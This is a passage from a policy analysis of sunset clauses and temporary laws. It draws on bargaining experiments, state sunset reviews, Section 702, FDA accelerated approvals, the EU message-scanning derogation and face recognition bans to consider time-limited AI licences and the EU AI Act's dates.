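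The commitment problem gives the weaker side a reason to reject an interim arrangement or to end it early, before the balance shifts too far. A side that expects to become stronger has the opposite incentive. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a case for accepting the costs of an arms race in the hope that the Soviet Union would back down first. Under Oslo the Palestinians were the side losing ground, but they had no easy way to end the arrangement early.

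### Deadlines in the laboratory

Negotiators often settle at the last minute. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. In bargaining experiments published by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker in 1988, agreements also bunched near the end of the allotted time. According to Gneezy and colleagues, changes in the set-up affected this bunching far less than they affected other features of the outcome, such as the terms.

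Late agreements do not show whether a deadline changes who gets what. To test that, Gneezy and colleagues designed a game for which theory predicts opposite outcomes with and without a deadline. A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens, worth five cents each. The proposer makes an offer, and if the responder rejects it, the proposer must either make a higher offer or end the game with both getting nothing.

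Without a deadline, responders who care only about money should keep refusing until they are offered 24 tokens, because the proposer would rather keep one token than none. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to hold out for more. The experimenters had 96 people, mostly students in Boston, play 25 games each, with a new random pairing every time.

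| Condition | Tokens for the responder in theory | Average accepted offer | Games without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three-minute deadline | 1 | 11.5 | 20% |
| One-minute deadline | 1 | 10.5 | 22% |

The deadline moved the split in the predicted direction, and the shorter deadline moved it further. But the effect was much smaller than the shift from 24 tokens to 1 that theory predicts, because people stayed close to an equal split. If regulators and developers behave at all similarly, an expiry date will improve the regulator's terms by less than the simple example suggests. A developer might reject final rules it considers unfair even when the alternative is no licence.

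Deadlines also raised the share of games that ended without agreement by about seven to nine percentage points, and in those games both players got nothing. *Bargaining and Deadlines* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which buyers and sellers also failed to agree in about a quarter of the rounds where both could have gained from a trade. The regulatory equivalent would be a useful licence lapsing without review.

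In the experiments of Gneezy and colleagues, the computer always enforced the deadline, so the results only show what happens when $p$ is zero. The hard question for a regulator is whether anyone believes the deadline will hold. An experiment by Bochet and colleagues comes closer to this question, with a deadline that is either fixed at 90 seconds or falls at a random moment up to 16 seconds later, but the players still know that the game will end. No laboratory game reproduces how hospitals can come to depend on an arrangement over several years, and the stakes in each of the Boston games were $1.25.

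### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each side as one person with one set of interests. Fearon acknowledges that states are not like this, and that a leader who has to win over ministries and interest groups may find it very hard to make a new offer at all. A leader may also reject a deal that is good for the country because it would be bad for the governing coalition. In 1999, for example, Netanyahu's public legal position stood in the way of a short extension of Oslo that might have suited both peoples. A regulator has a similar problem if a minister who has praised a product must approve its withdrawal.

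The number of parties also matters. Gneezy and colleagues ran a version of their game in which the proposer could give up on one responder and turn to another. Without a deadline, the average accepted offer fell from 13.3 tokens to 10.6. With a three-minute deadline it fell to 8.5, and to about 7 in the last five games, when the players had gained experience. Competition among responders strengthened the proposer. Similarly, a regulator that can choose among several suppliers of X-ray systems is in a better position than one that depends on a single supplier. But a divided side can become unable to agree to anything if each faction can block a deal and none can deliver one.

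Violence does not fit easily into the models either. In them, the loss from waiting is usually a steady amount that both sides know in advance, and only the negotiators can end the talks. In a real conflict, people outside the talks can use violence to increase that loss suddenly, and they may do so because they want the talks to fail. AI licensing has no close equivalent, although a serious accident shortly before a deadline could change what each side is willing to accept.

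Finally, people make mistakes. In the game without a deadline, responders turned down an offer of 13 tokens 128 times, and in 25 of those cases the proposer ended the game. Gneezy and colleagues calculate that a responder who rejected 13 in the hope of getting 14 could expect only about 11.3. The X-ray developer could similarly misjudge the chance of an extension. If it believes the chance is 90 percent when it is really 50, it will turn down final rules worth 5 a year for a gamble worth 3. Half the time the licence will then lapse, although both sides would have preferred the final rules.

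## Counted outcomes of temporary laws and conditional drug approvals

In the bargaining example, the X-ray developer's decision depended on $p$, the chance that the regulator would extend its licence when the term ran out. Earlier temporary laws and licences might provide an estimate of $p$. Legislatures have passed temporary statutes for centuries, and since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some drugs onto the market while their makers gather better evidence. The drug approvals give better numbers because researchers can list every one and look up what became of it. Temporary statutes are harder to count, and legislators often set end dates for reasons that have little to do with learning.

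### Temporary statutes and how they ended

Gersen writes that most of the legislation Congress passes is in some sense temporary, and the temporary laws in his historical survey had varied outcomes. Early American legislatures passed riot acts for terms of one to three years and, except in Connecticut, let them expire. In 1705 England first allowed honest bankrupts to escape their old debts, under a three-year statute that Parliament renewed several times until a new act replaced it in 1732. The first US bankruptcy act was to last five years from 1800, but Congress repealed it after three. In 1978 Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials, gave the law a five-year term, renewed it several times and then let it lapse. Japan kept its temporary laws for restructuring the textile industry in force for twenty years.

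Gersen chose these cases to show how varied temporary laws are, so readers can't estimate proportions from them. He thinks early repeal is rare because opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight it in the second year, since blocking renewal in the third takes less effort. A count of lapsed laws will therefore include some that opponents would have tried to repeal if there had been no end date. Interest groups treat a ten-year law as permanent for most of its term and lobby accordingly.

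The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that this would make legislators debate the need for an army and give the opposition a regular chance to alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators might examine a renewal less closely than a new law, and they might have repealed a plainly harmful permanent law anyway. Congress still funds an army under the same clause, but we would expect that whether the debates were serious or a formality.

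### State sunset reviews

The largest deliberate trial of sunset clauses began in Colorado in 1976, with a law that would close state agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, counts 36 states with some version of the idea by 1982. Congress debated a general sunset law for federal agencies but never passed one.

*There Goes the Sun* (Knee Center, 2026) explains that a Texas agency under sunset review first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that legislators continue, reform or abolish the agency. If they do nothing, the agency closes. In Washington State, the legislative audit committee, JLARC, reviews an agency or programme a year before its end date. If the legislature does not act, the programme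 ends, and the laws behind it expire a year later.

Because these states combine a sunset clause with a review, an unreviewed lapse should be rare, but an agency can still lapse after a thorough review. In 2019, after the Texas commission had recommended moving the State Board of Plumbing Examiners into a larger licensing department, the two chambers could not agree on a bill, so the board and the state's plumbing law were due to expire. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey to extend both until 2021, arguing that Texas needed licensed plumbers to rebuild.

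The states closed 271 boards and agencies in the first six years, about 45 a year. By January 1989 the total had reached 325, so the pace had dropped to about eight a year. The early reviews may have removed the agencies that were easiest to close, or legislators may have lost interest. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar whom Gersen cites, suspected that the reviews abolished only trivial regulations that states would have repealed anyway.

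These totals also do not include how many agencies came up for review, so we cannot use them to calculate what share survived. The number of closures is not a good measure of success either, because legislators merged or reorganised many other agencies, and a careful review might well lead to either of those outcomes.

In the early 1980s, Common Cause, a citizens' group that had campaigned for sunset laws, surveyed all 35 states that had them. Two-thirds of the respondents named efficiency and public accountability as main benefits. This is weak evidence, since the respondents came from states that were running sunset reviews, and most of the laws followed principles that Common Cause had proposed. At the time of the survey, only North Carolina had formally given up automatic termination.

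Using figures from 2009, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists five states that had repealed their sunset laws, one with an inactive programme and three that held reviews irregularly. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records that South Dakota suspended its law in 1979 and in 2012 repealed a later requirement for committees to review agencies each year. A Georgia act, described in *Professions and Businesses Review, Continuation, Re-establishment, or Termination of Regulatory Agencies*, ended the state auditor's duty to audit certain regulatory agencies every six years and repealed the dates on which some of them would have closed.

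Gersen attributes the retreat largely to the cost of the reviews, whose benefits seemed small or uncertain.

A recent statistical study by Jones and Quandt is more favourable. Quandt, summarising it in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that agency sunsets were associated with the most consistent gains, although the size and durability of those gains varied between states. Sunsets for individual rules helped only where legislators exercised real oversight and a rule lapsed unless they acted. He concludes that without a credible threat of expiry the dates become "symbolic deadlines". This agrees with the bargaining models, but states with demanding reviews may also be better governed in other ways, which would produce the same pattern. Fagan and Bilgel compared temporary and permanent laws directly in a sample of congressional bills, but they measured which bills passed, not how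 long the laws lasted.

### Tax provisions that Congress keeps renewing

Since the late 1970s Congress has renewed one group of temporary tax breaks so regularly that tax lawyers call them "extenders". The best known is the tax credit for business research, created in 1981. Congress extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, leaving only one gap in coverage, from mid-1995 to mid-1996. Congress also extended the larger tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 for two years when they neared expiry, then made most of them permanent in January 2013. In July 2025 it made most of the 2017 cuts in personal income tax permanent.

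A company that estimated $p$ from the research credit alone would put it above 90 percent, high enough for the X-ray developer to wait for its extension.

Budget rules explain much of this record. Official estimates generally count the cost of a tax cut only until its expiry date, so legislators can make it look cheaper by giving it a short term, even if everyone expects a renewal. The date then serves an accounting purpose, and nobody needs to learn anything before it arrives. Kysar concludes that legislatures should prefer permanent laws. Fagan and Faure (2012) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* that her case is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly. They seem right to treat tax separately. The beneficiaries of a tax break know exactly what they would lose, and the break usually comes up for renewal without anything like the Texas commission's inquiry.

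### The assault weapons ban

The assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004, although there was evidence about its effects and considerable support for keeping it. It had banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of large ammunition magazines. People who already owned them could keep and sell them.

In a 2004 report to the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper and two colleagues found that criminals were using the banned weapons less often. But they considered it too early to judge the ban's full effect on gun violence because so many older magazines were still in circulation, and they expected renewal to have a small effect at best. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban ended on 13 September.

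The default rule almost certainly decided the outcome. A Senate with 52 votes for renewal would hardly have voted to repeal a permanent ban. Researchers had reviewed the law before it lapsed, but Congress never reached a joint judgement on their findings.

The exemption for existing weapons made that judgement harder, because the ban's effects were still developing when its term ended. A temporary restriction on AI systems could have the same problem if it exempted systems that developers had already released. According to *After the sunset*, temporary legislation can also affect behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A law's expiry date is therefore only a rough guide to when its effects begin to fade.

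### Section 702 after its deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. They also collect messages from Americans in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. Congress first granted a similar power in August 2007, in a 180-day law that expired the following February. It enacted Section 702 in July 2008 with an end date, and set a new one at each renewal (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025).

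Congress generally changed the law when renewing it, though repeated renewal can look like hardening. In 2024 it added restraints, ordering yearly training for FBI staff who search the data and banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but it also widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives FBI figures showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 act cannot be the sole cause of the decline, because it wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. Searches also rose in 2025, from 5,518 the year before.

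The act set the next end date for 20 April 2026. As that date approached, a group of legislators from both parties held out for a warrant requirement, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). A further extension lasted until 12 June. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence had hardened Democratic opposition, even among strong supporters of the programme. The vote that let the law expire was therefore partly about this appointment.

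Section 702's automatic repeal took effect on 12 June, but collection continued. A transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, weeks before the April deadline. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

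The clause keeps the companies' duties and their protection from lawsuits in force, though some legislators feared that companies would stop cooperating. In 2008, the surveillance court upheld orders that outlasted the 180-day law. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected legal challenges to fail.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to do so before the newly elected Congress took office, but critics still insisted on a warrant requirement. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each surveillance target once the current approval runs out.

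Congress has renewed Section 702, amended it and let it expire, but agencies are still using it. The transition clause delayed the practical deadline by nine months, and a new court approval shortly before a sunset date can extend that use by almost a year. A regulator could weaken a deadline in the same way if it let the X-ray system stay in every hospital whose contract was still running on 1 March 2029.

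The surveillance power also had advocates inside government that the weapons ban lacked. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, and the officials who depend on that information can press Congress for renewal. No agency needed the weapons ban for its everyday work. Two cases are too few to prove that this made the difference, but it is consistent with the role of reliance in the bargaining example.

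### How a drug gets a conditional licence

The FDA created its *accelerated approval* programme in 1992, after patients and their advocates pressed for earlier access to treatments for serious diseases. It works in four steps:

1. The company shows that the drug improves a *surrogate measure*, such as the size of a tumour, which the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life.
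2. The FDA approves the drug for a particular use, known as an indication, and the company starts selling it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients really benefit.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that the early trials used at the first step are often small and lack a control group, so it is hard to know how the same patients would have done on another treatment. A drug may also shrink tumours without prolonging life.

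The European Union's *conditional marketing authorisation*, in use since 2006, also lets a company sell a drug while it completes its studies. The authorisation lasts one year but remains valid while the authorities consider renewing it.

| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Term | No end date | One year, renewable |
| If the company does nothing | The drug stays on sale until the FDA withdraws approval | The authorisation expires |
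| If the regulator does nothing | The drug stays on sale | The drug stays on sale once the company has applied for renewal |

The European rule on conditional drug approvals mainly forces the company to apply for renewal each year, although it looks like a sunset clause. If the company applies on time, a slow decision doesn't threaten its sales. In its review of the first ten years, the European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, while the authorities had revoked none.

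Regulators can refuse a renewal, however. In 2014 the EU conditionally authorised ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewal because later studies had not confirmed a benefit. The company asked them to reconsider, and the European Commission later sent the case back for further review. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, almost eleven years after the authorisation, but pointed to rules under which individual countries could let patients continue treatment.

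### How many drugs proved their benefit

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the indications given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. This figure includes recent approvals whose trials were not yet due, so the share with overdue trials was smaller.

A 2022 audit by the inspector general of the US health department, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, covered 278 drug applications with accelerated approval. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those, or about 13 percent of all the applications, had at least one trial past its original completion date. A few trials were more than five years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with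 overdue trials.

Approval itself causes part of the delay. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might be given another treatment. The company also has less reason to hurry, since it is already selling the drug and a bad result could end its sales.

*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 71 cancer drugs the FDA had approved on trials without a comparison group took an average of 3.8 years to convert to full approval, and the longest took 17.6. In China, 25 such drugs took 2.3 years on average and at most 4.3. China's system is much newer, so its average cannot yet include a drug that will take ten years to convert, though the system may also be faster. Both averages leave out drugs that never converted, so they understate the wait.

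The time a drug takes to reach full approval may also indicate how good the drug is. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to full approval by August 2024. Conversion took longer for drugs that had shown little benefit or raised safety concerns at the start, and less time for drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a large benefit. The paper advises doctors and patients to treat a long delay as a warning. A regulator could treat the X-ray developer's missing data the same way, although a trial can also be slow because the disease is rare or because patients live a long time.

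Full approval of a drug does not prove that it helps patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, which allowed more than five years for results on each.

| Outcome | Indications | Share of 46 |
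|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Shown to improve survival or quality of life | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Even if the FDA converted all 20 of the drugs with a proven benefit, it also converted at least nine without one. It often accepted evidence that a drug delayed the cancer's growth. Such a delay may be valuable in itself, and it can be the only practical measure where patients survive for many years. The FDA made these conversions deliberately, so they were not hardening. But it applied a less demanding test than many patients probably expect from the words "regular approval".

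The same figures give a rough estimate of $p$ for a company that does not show a clear benefit. Twenty-six of the 46 indications had not shown one, and the FDA or the companies withdrew at most ten of those, so at least 16, or 62 percent, kept their approval. If the X-ray developer expected the same odds of keeping its licence, it would value refusing the final rules at about 3.7 a year, so it would accept rules worth 5 but reject rules worth 3. The estimate is crude because seven of the drugs were still awaiting a decision and some of the others had met the FDA's own standard.

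### The 2022 reform

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows why Congress wanted faster withdrawals. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company contested the proposal and got a public hearing two years later. The FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, after twelve years on the market and about four years after the failed trial.

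Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the time of approval. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and they now break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. Congress replaced the formal hearing on withdrawing approval with a shorter procedure that includes a written appeal and public comment. It did not give approvals an end date, so a drug still stays on the market unless someone acts to remove it.

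The early signs are encouraging. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve a lymphoma drug from Regeneron for two uses. According to Regeneron, the only obstacle was that the confirmatory trials were not far enough along in enrolling patients. The decision made the company bear the cost of delay before it had any sales to protect. A month earlier the FDA had used the new withdrawal procedure for the first time, on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But this was an easy first test, because the company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021.

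It is too soon to measure the reform's effect on conversion and withdrawal rates. If new approvals take as long to convert as the 71 earlier cancer drugs did, those granted just after the reform would reach a decision, on average, only in late 2026. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* tracks approvals up to 2022, so almost all of them predate the new law.

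It will also be hard to tell what caused any later improvement. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the typical time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the decade they studied, and in 2021 the FDA had begun publicly reviewing cancer approvals whose trials had failed. Some of the change came from the FDA making more use of powers it already had.

### Using these rates for AI

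A base rate is most useful when the new case resembles the old ones. Among AI rules, the closest match to the drug approvals is a conditional licence for a product with one medical purpose, such as the X-ray system. If such a licence has no end date, the drug record suggests that a considerable share of studies will be late and some products will stay in use without proof of benefit. A new AI regulator might do worse than the FDA, which has long experience and strong legal powers.

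The comparison with drugs weakens once the developer updates its system. A pill sold in year four has the same active ingredient as the one tested in year one. Cancer drugs took an average of 3.8 years to convert to full approval, and in that time an AI developer might replace its underlying model several times. The developer could then meet its deadline with a study of a version that nobody uses any more, which might be weak evidence about the product in hospitals.

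Drug regulators and companies also agree before a trial what it will measure, and death is a clear outcome even when researchers argue about surrogates. Missed tumours are a fairly clear measure for the X-ray system. A general-purpose model, however, has thousands of uses, and the harm that worries a regulator most may never have happened. If nobody can agree what would count as a successful confirmatory study of such a model, the share of drugs that passed theirs is a poor guide to how many models would pass.

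Some evidence about AI should be easier to collect than evidence about drugs. Researchers can test an X-ray system on old scans from patients whose later diagnoses they know, without waiting years for deaths or persuading anyone to give up a treatment. A developer that is late with that kind of study has fewer excuses than a drug company. But old scans cannot show how doctors behave when they start to rely on the system, so some of the evidence would still have to come from hospitals using it.

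The drug figures are of little use for temporary deployment restrictions, where the same default has the opposite effect. The weapons ban is closer in form, but it is a single case. The ban and Section 702 suggest that when a restriction needs a vote to survive, its renewal may depend on who lobbies for it and what else legislators are fighting over the month it expires.

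## Digital and AI laws with time limits

Few digital laws have a set end date, and fewer have reached it. The most instructive example is a European regulation that let companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material while legislators negotiated a permanent law. Like Oslo II, it governed an interim period whose length depended on difficult talks, but it had a true sunset clause, which took effect in April 2026.

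### The EU's temporary permission to scan messages

Some webmail and messaging companies voluntarily search their users' messages for signs of child abuse. They compare images and videos with digital fingerprints (hashes) of verified abuse material, and may also use AI classifiers to look for signs that an adult is grooming a child. Until December 2020 these searches only had to comply with general data protection law. A new definition in EU telecoms law then brought the companies under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications and makes no specific allowance for such searches. In July 2021 legislators adopted a temporary exemption.

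| Decision | End date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021: first regulation | 3 August 2024 | Voluntary scanning becomes lawful, on conditions |
| April 2024: extension | 3 April 2026 | Companies must report in a structured format |
| March 2026: Parliament rejects a second extension | None | The permission lapses after 3 April |
| July 2026: new regulation | 3 April 2028 | The permission returns, without encrypted messages |

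The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the version of the exemption now in force, allows a company to scan if it uses the least intrusive technology available, has a person confirm newly detected material before reporting it, and publishes its error rates every year. A permanent law was supposed to replace the exemption. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed one in May 2022, and negotiators were still discussing it four years later.

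The first deadline caused little trouble. The Commission had published a review in December 2023, but the companies' figures were too patchy for it to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Parliament settled its position on 7 February 2024 and reached a deal with the Council, which represents the member states, eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation on extension of derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Legislators therefore renewed the permission without knowing whether the evidence justified it, but they also introduced a new reporting format that was meant to produce comparable statistics, according to a Council statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024).

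In December 2025, fifteen weeks before the second deadline, the Commission proposed extending the exemption by another two years. The Council accepted this unchanged. Parliament wanted the exemption to end in August 2027, and wanted companies to look for grooming or previously unknown images only after a concrete report, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Talks failed on 16 March. A spokesperson for the Council's presidency blamed Parliament's insistence on changing the scope, as reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

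Neither institution had concluded that scanning should stop. Two weeks before the rejection, Parliament had voted for a shorter and narrower extension. Some members who voted against the proposal did want to end scanning, but the lapse as a whole looks more like the laboratory games in which players ran out of time to reach a deal that could have benefited both.

The effect on companies is less clear than the effect on the law. apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026) quotes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap as saying they would continue taking voluntary measures. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in Parliament that campaigned to restore the exemption, complained in *Immediate child protection online is essential* that platforms had been "legally barred" from flagging abuse material. Both statements could be true, because losing a legal permission changes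 what companies do only if someone enforces the underlying prohibition.

### How the permission came back

After the March vote, Parliament called on the Commission to withdraw its proposal (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council instead adopted its own position on 2 July and sent it to Parliament for a second reading, which has different voting rules. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the scanning, explains in *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) that a text passes at second reading unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes, rejects or amends it. Absences therefore help the text, and more than a hundred members were absent on 9 July, at the last session before the summer break.

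That day 314 members voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted to keep it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The opponents had three more votes than in March but lost, because in July they needed a majority of all members, whereas in March the proposal itself had needed a majority in favour. The Iran deal's snapback procedure had also required a measure's opponents to win a vote to stop it.

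EDRi argues that under the usual rules Parliament would have rejected the exemption again. That is right about the first vote, but members then amended the text. CADE's *European Parliament moves to exclude encrypted chats from voluntary message scanning* reports that two amendments excluding end-to-end encrypted messages passed with 369 and 362 votes. Parliament then voted 286 to 276 against rejecting the amended version. The procedure gave members time to reach a compromise that more of them supported than opposed.

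The Council accepted the amendments on 23 July. Hungary voted against and Belgium abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The exemption applied again from 31 July, after a gap of almost four months.

France voted in favour but recorded a serious concern about excluding encrypted messages, and asked for a clear distinction between the temporary text and the permanent one. EDRi, by contrast, hopes the vote will strengthen Parliament's position in talks on the permanent text. Oslo II's no-prejudice clause was meant to prevent this kind of influence.

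### Who gained from the delay

Before 2026 the interim rule was acceptable to almost everyone in the negotiations. Companies were allowed to scan but not required to, whereas the permanent law might require it. Governments that favoured scanning already had it without having to agree on a lasting system. Members of Parliament who feared compulsory scanning had a reason to prefer voluntary scanning. The European Parliament says it had been ready to negotiate the permanent law since November 2023, but talks with the Council began only in December 2025. In Fearon's model, parties delay agreement in this way when waiting does them little harm. The harm fell mainly on people outside the talks, such as users whose private messages a classifier had wrongly flagged.

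After the lapse, delay suited the opponents of scanning for the first time, and the Council produced a new text within three months. A working sunset clause does seem to have made the parties act, but they produced another temporary rule. Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) warned in June that reviving the exemption could derail the talks on the longer-term law. By August, according to EDRi, negotiators in those talks had agreed to protect encryption and to drop provisions on age verification, but still disagreed on whether scanning should be compulsory and whether it should be limited to suspects.

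The new regulation also requires a review, but the timing is poor because the report may come only nine weeks before the exemption expires. By the end of January 2028, eighteen months after the start, the Commission must report on error rates, proportionality and the number of children identified. Last time, a proposal made fifteen weeks before the deadline came too late to pass. If the Commission waits for the report before proposing anything, legislators will again have to choose between renewing the exemption in a hurry and letting it lapse. By then, an exemption that legislators planned for three years will have applied for most of seven years.

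### Face recognition bans with four different endings

The clearest examples of temporary restrictions on deploying an AI technology involve face recognition. California's Assembly Bill 1215 barred police from using face recognition or other biometric surveillance with their body cameras from 1 January 2020 until 1 January 2023. The law required no study. The legislature did not extend the ban, so it expired on schedule, and a 2023 bill to restore it did not become law.

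The restriction lapsed without review, although this may have had little immediate effect. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had already said in 2019 that it would not put face matching on its cameras. Few people lobby for or against a restriction that nobody is trying to get around, so legislators can easily forget it.

New York passed a different kind of law in 2020, after a school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a face recognition system. The law stopped schools from buying or using biometric identification until 1 July 2022, or until the state's education commissioner authorised it, whichever came later. It also required a state technology office to study the subject first. The office published its report late, in August 2023, thirteen months after the earliest date on which the ban could have ended, but the "whichever came later" wording kept the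 ban in force. Under California's clause, schools could have installed the systems during those months.

The report found that the risks of face recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits, and noted higher error rates for some groups, including women and people of colour. In September 2023 the commissioner banned face recognition in schools permanently. She ended the restriction on other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, and left their use to local districts. The study led to both decisions, and the difference between them suggests that its findings influenced the permanent ban, even though the prohibition would have continued by default.

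Italy suspended face recognition cameras in public places at the end of 2021, for both public bodies and private companies, with exceptions for the police and courts. The suspension was to last until a new law regulated the technology, or until 31 December 2023 at the latest. With no such law in place, legislators in 2023 extended the suspension to the end of 2025, in a decree that also moved other legislative deadlines. They did not have to review any evidence first. From February 2025, the EU AI Act's limits on live face recognition by police, which have no end date, partly overlapped with the suspension.

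In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would not let police use its face recognition service for one year. It hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. It published no review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned anything during the year or simply found the pause easier to keep than to end. Because the pause was voluntary, Amazon could drop it at will, and no court could have enforced the extension. The extension also has no end date that would prompt journalists to ask about it.

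### Dates in the EU AI Act that end nothing

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains many dates, but the Act as a whole has no expiry date. The provision that most resembles one is Article 97, which gives the Commission the power, for five years from 1 August 2024, to amend parts of the Act without new legislation. Those parts include the list of high-risk uses and the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

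The Commission must report on the power nine months before the five years are up. The power then continues for another five years by *tacit renewal* unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the period. Legislators who want to prevent renewal have to object by about the start of May 2029, and the report they receive will come from the Commission, which holds the power. They may also revoke the power at any time, so the deadline adds little to their legal position, but it does give them a set time to consider the question.

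Continuing the power by default is easier to defend here than in most of the earlier cases. Letting a power to update rules expire may do more harm than letting a rule expire when the field changes quickly. If the power lapsed by oversight, the Act would stay in force with an old list and an old computing threshold that only a full legislative procedure could change.

The Act's review clauses are more demanding on paper. The Commission must assess every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and must evaluate wider matters, such as governance, every four years. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, points out that the Commission decides what follows from a review. No national authority or independent agency can force a revision, even if it has seen the harm at first hand. He also considers both intervals far too long for AI. This criticism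 is stronger for the four-year reviews, since an annual review that led to action would be quick by the standards of EU law.

### Postponing the start

The Act's most important start date in 2026 was 2 August, when its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as systems that sort job applications, were due to take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from August 2027 to August 2028.

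A start date gives developers a temporary freedom from the rules, which ends unless legislators act. Developers who wanted more time therefore needed new legislation, and legislators passed it six days before the rules were due to apply. The main argument for delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 treated the two new dates as the latest possible ones, and the duties would have started earlier if the standards were available. A company that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing from its effort. The next company to face a start date will have seen this and raised its estimate of $p$, the chance of an extension in the bargaining example.

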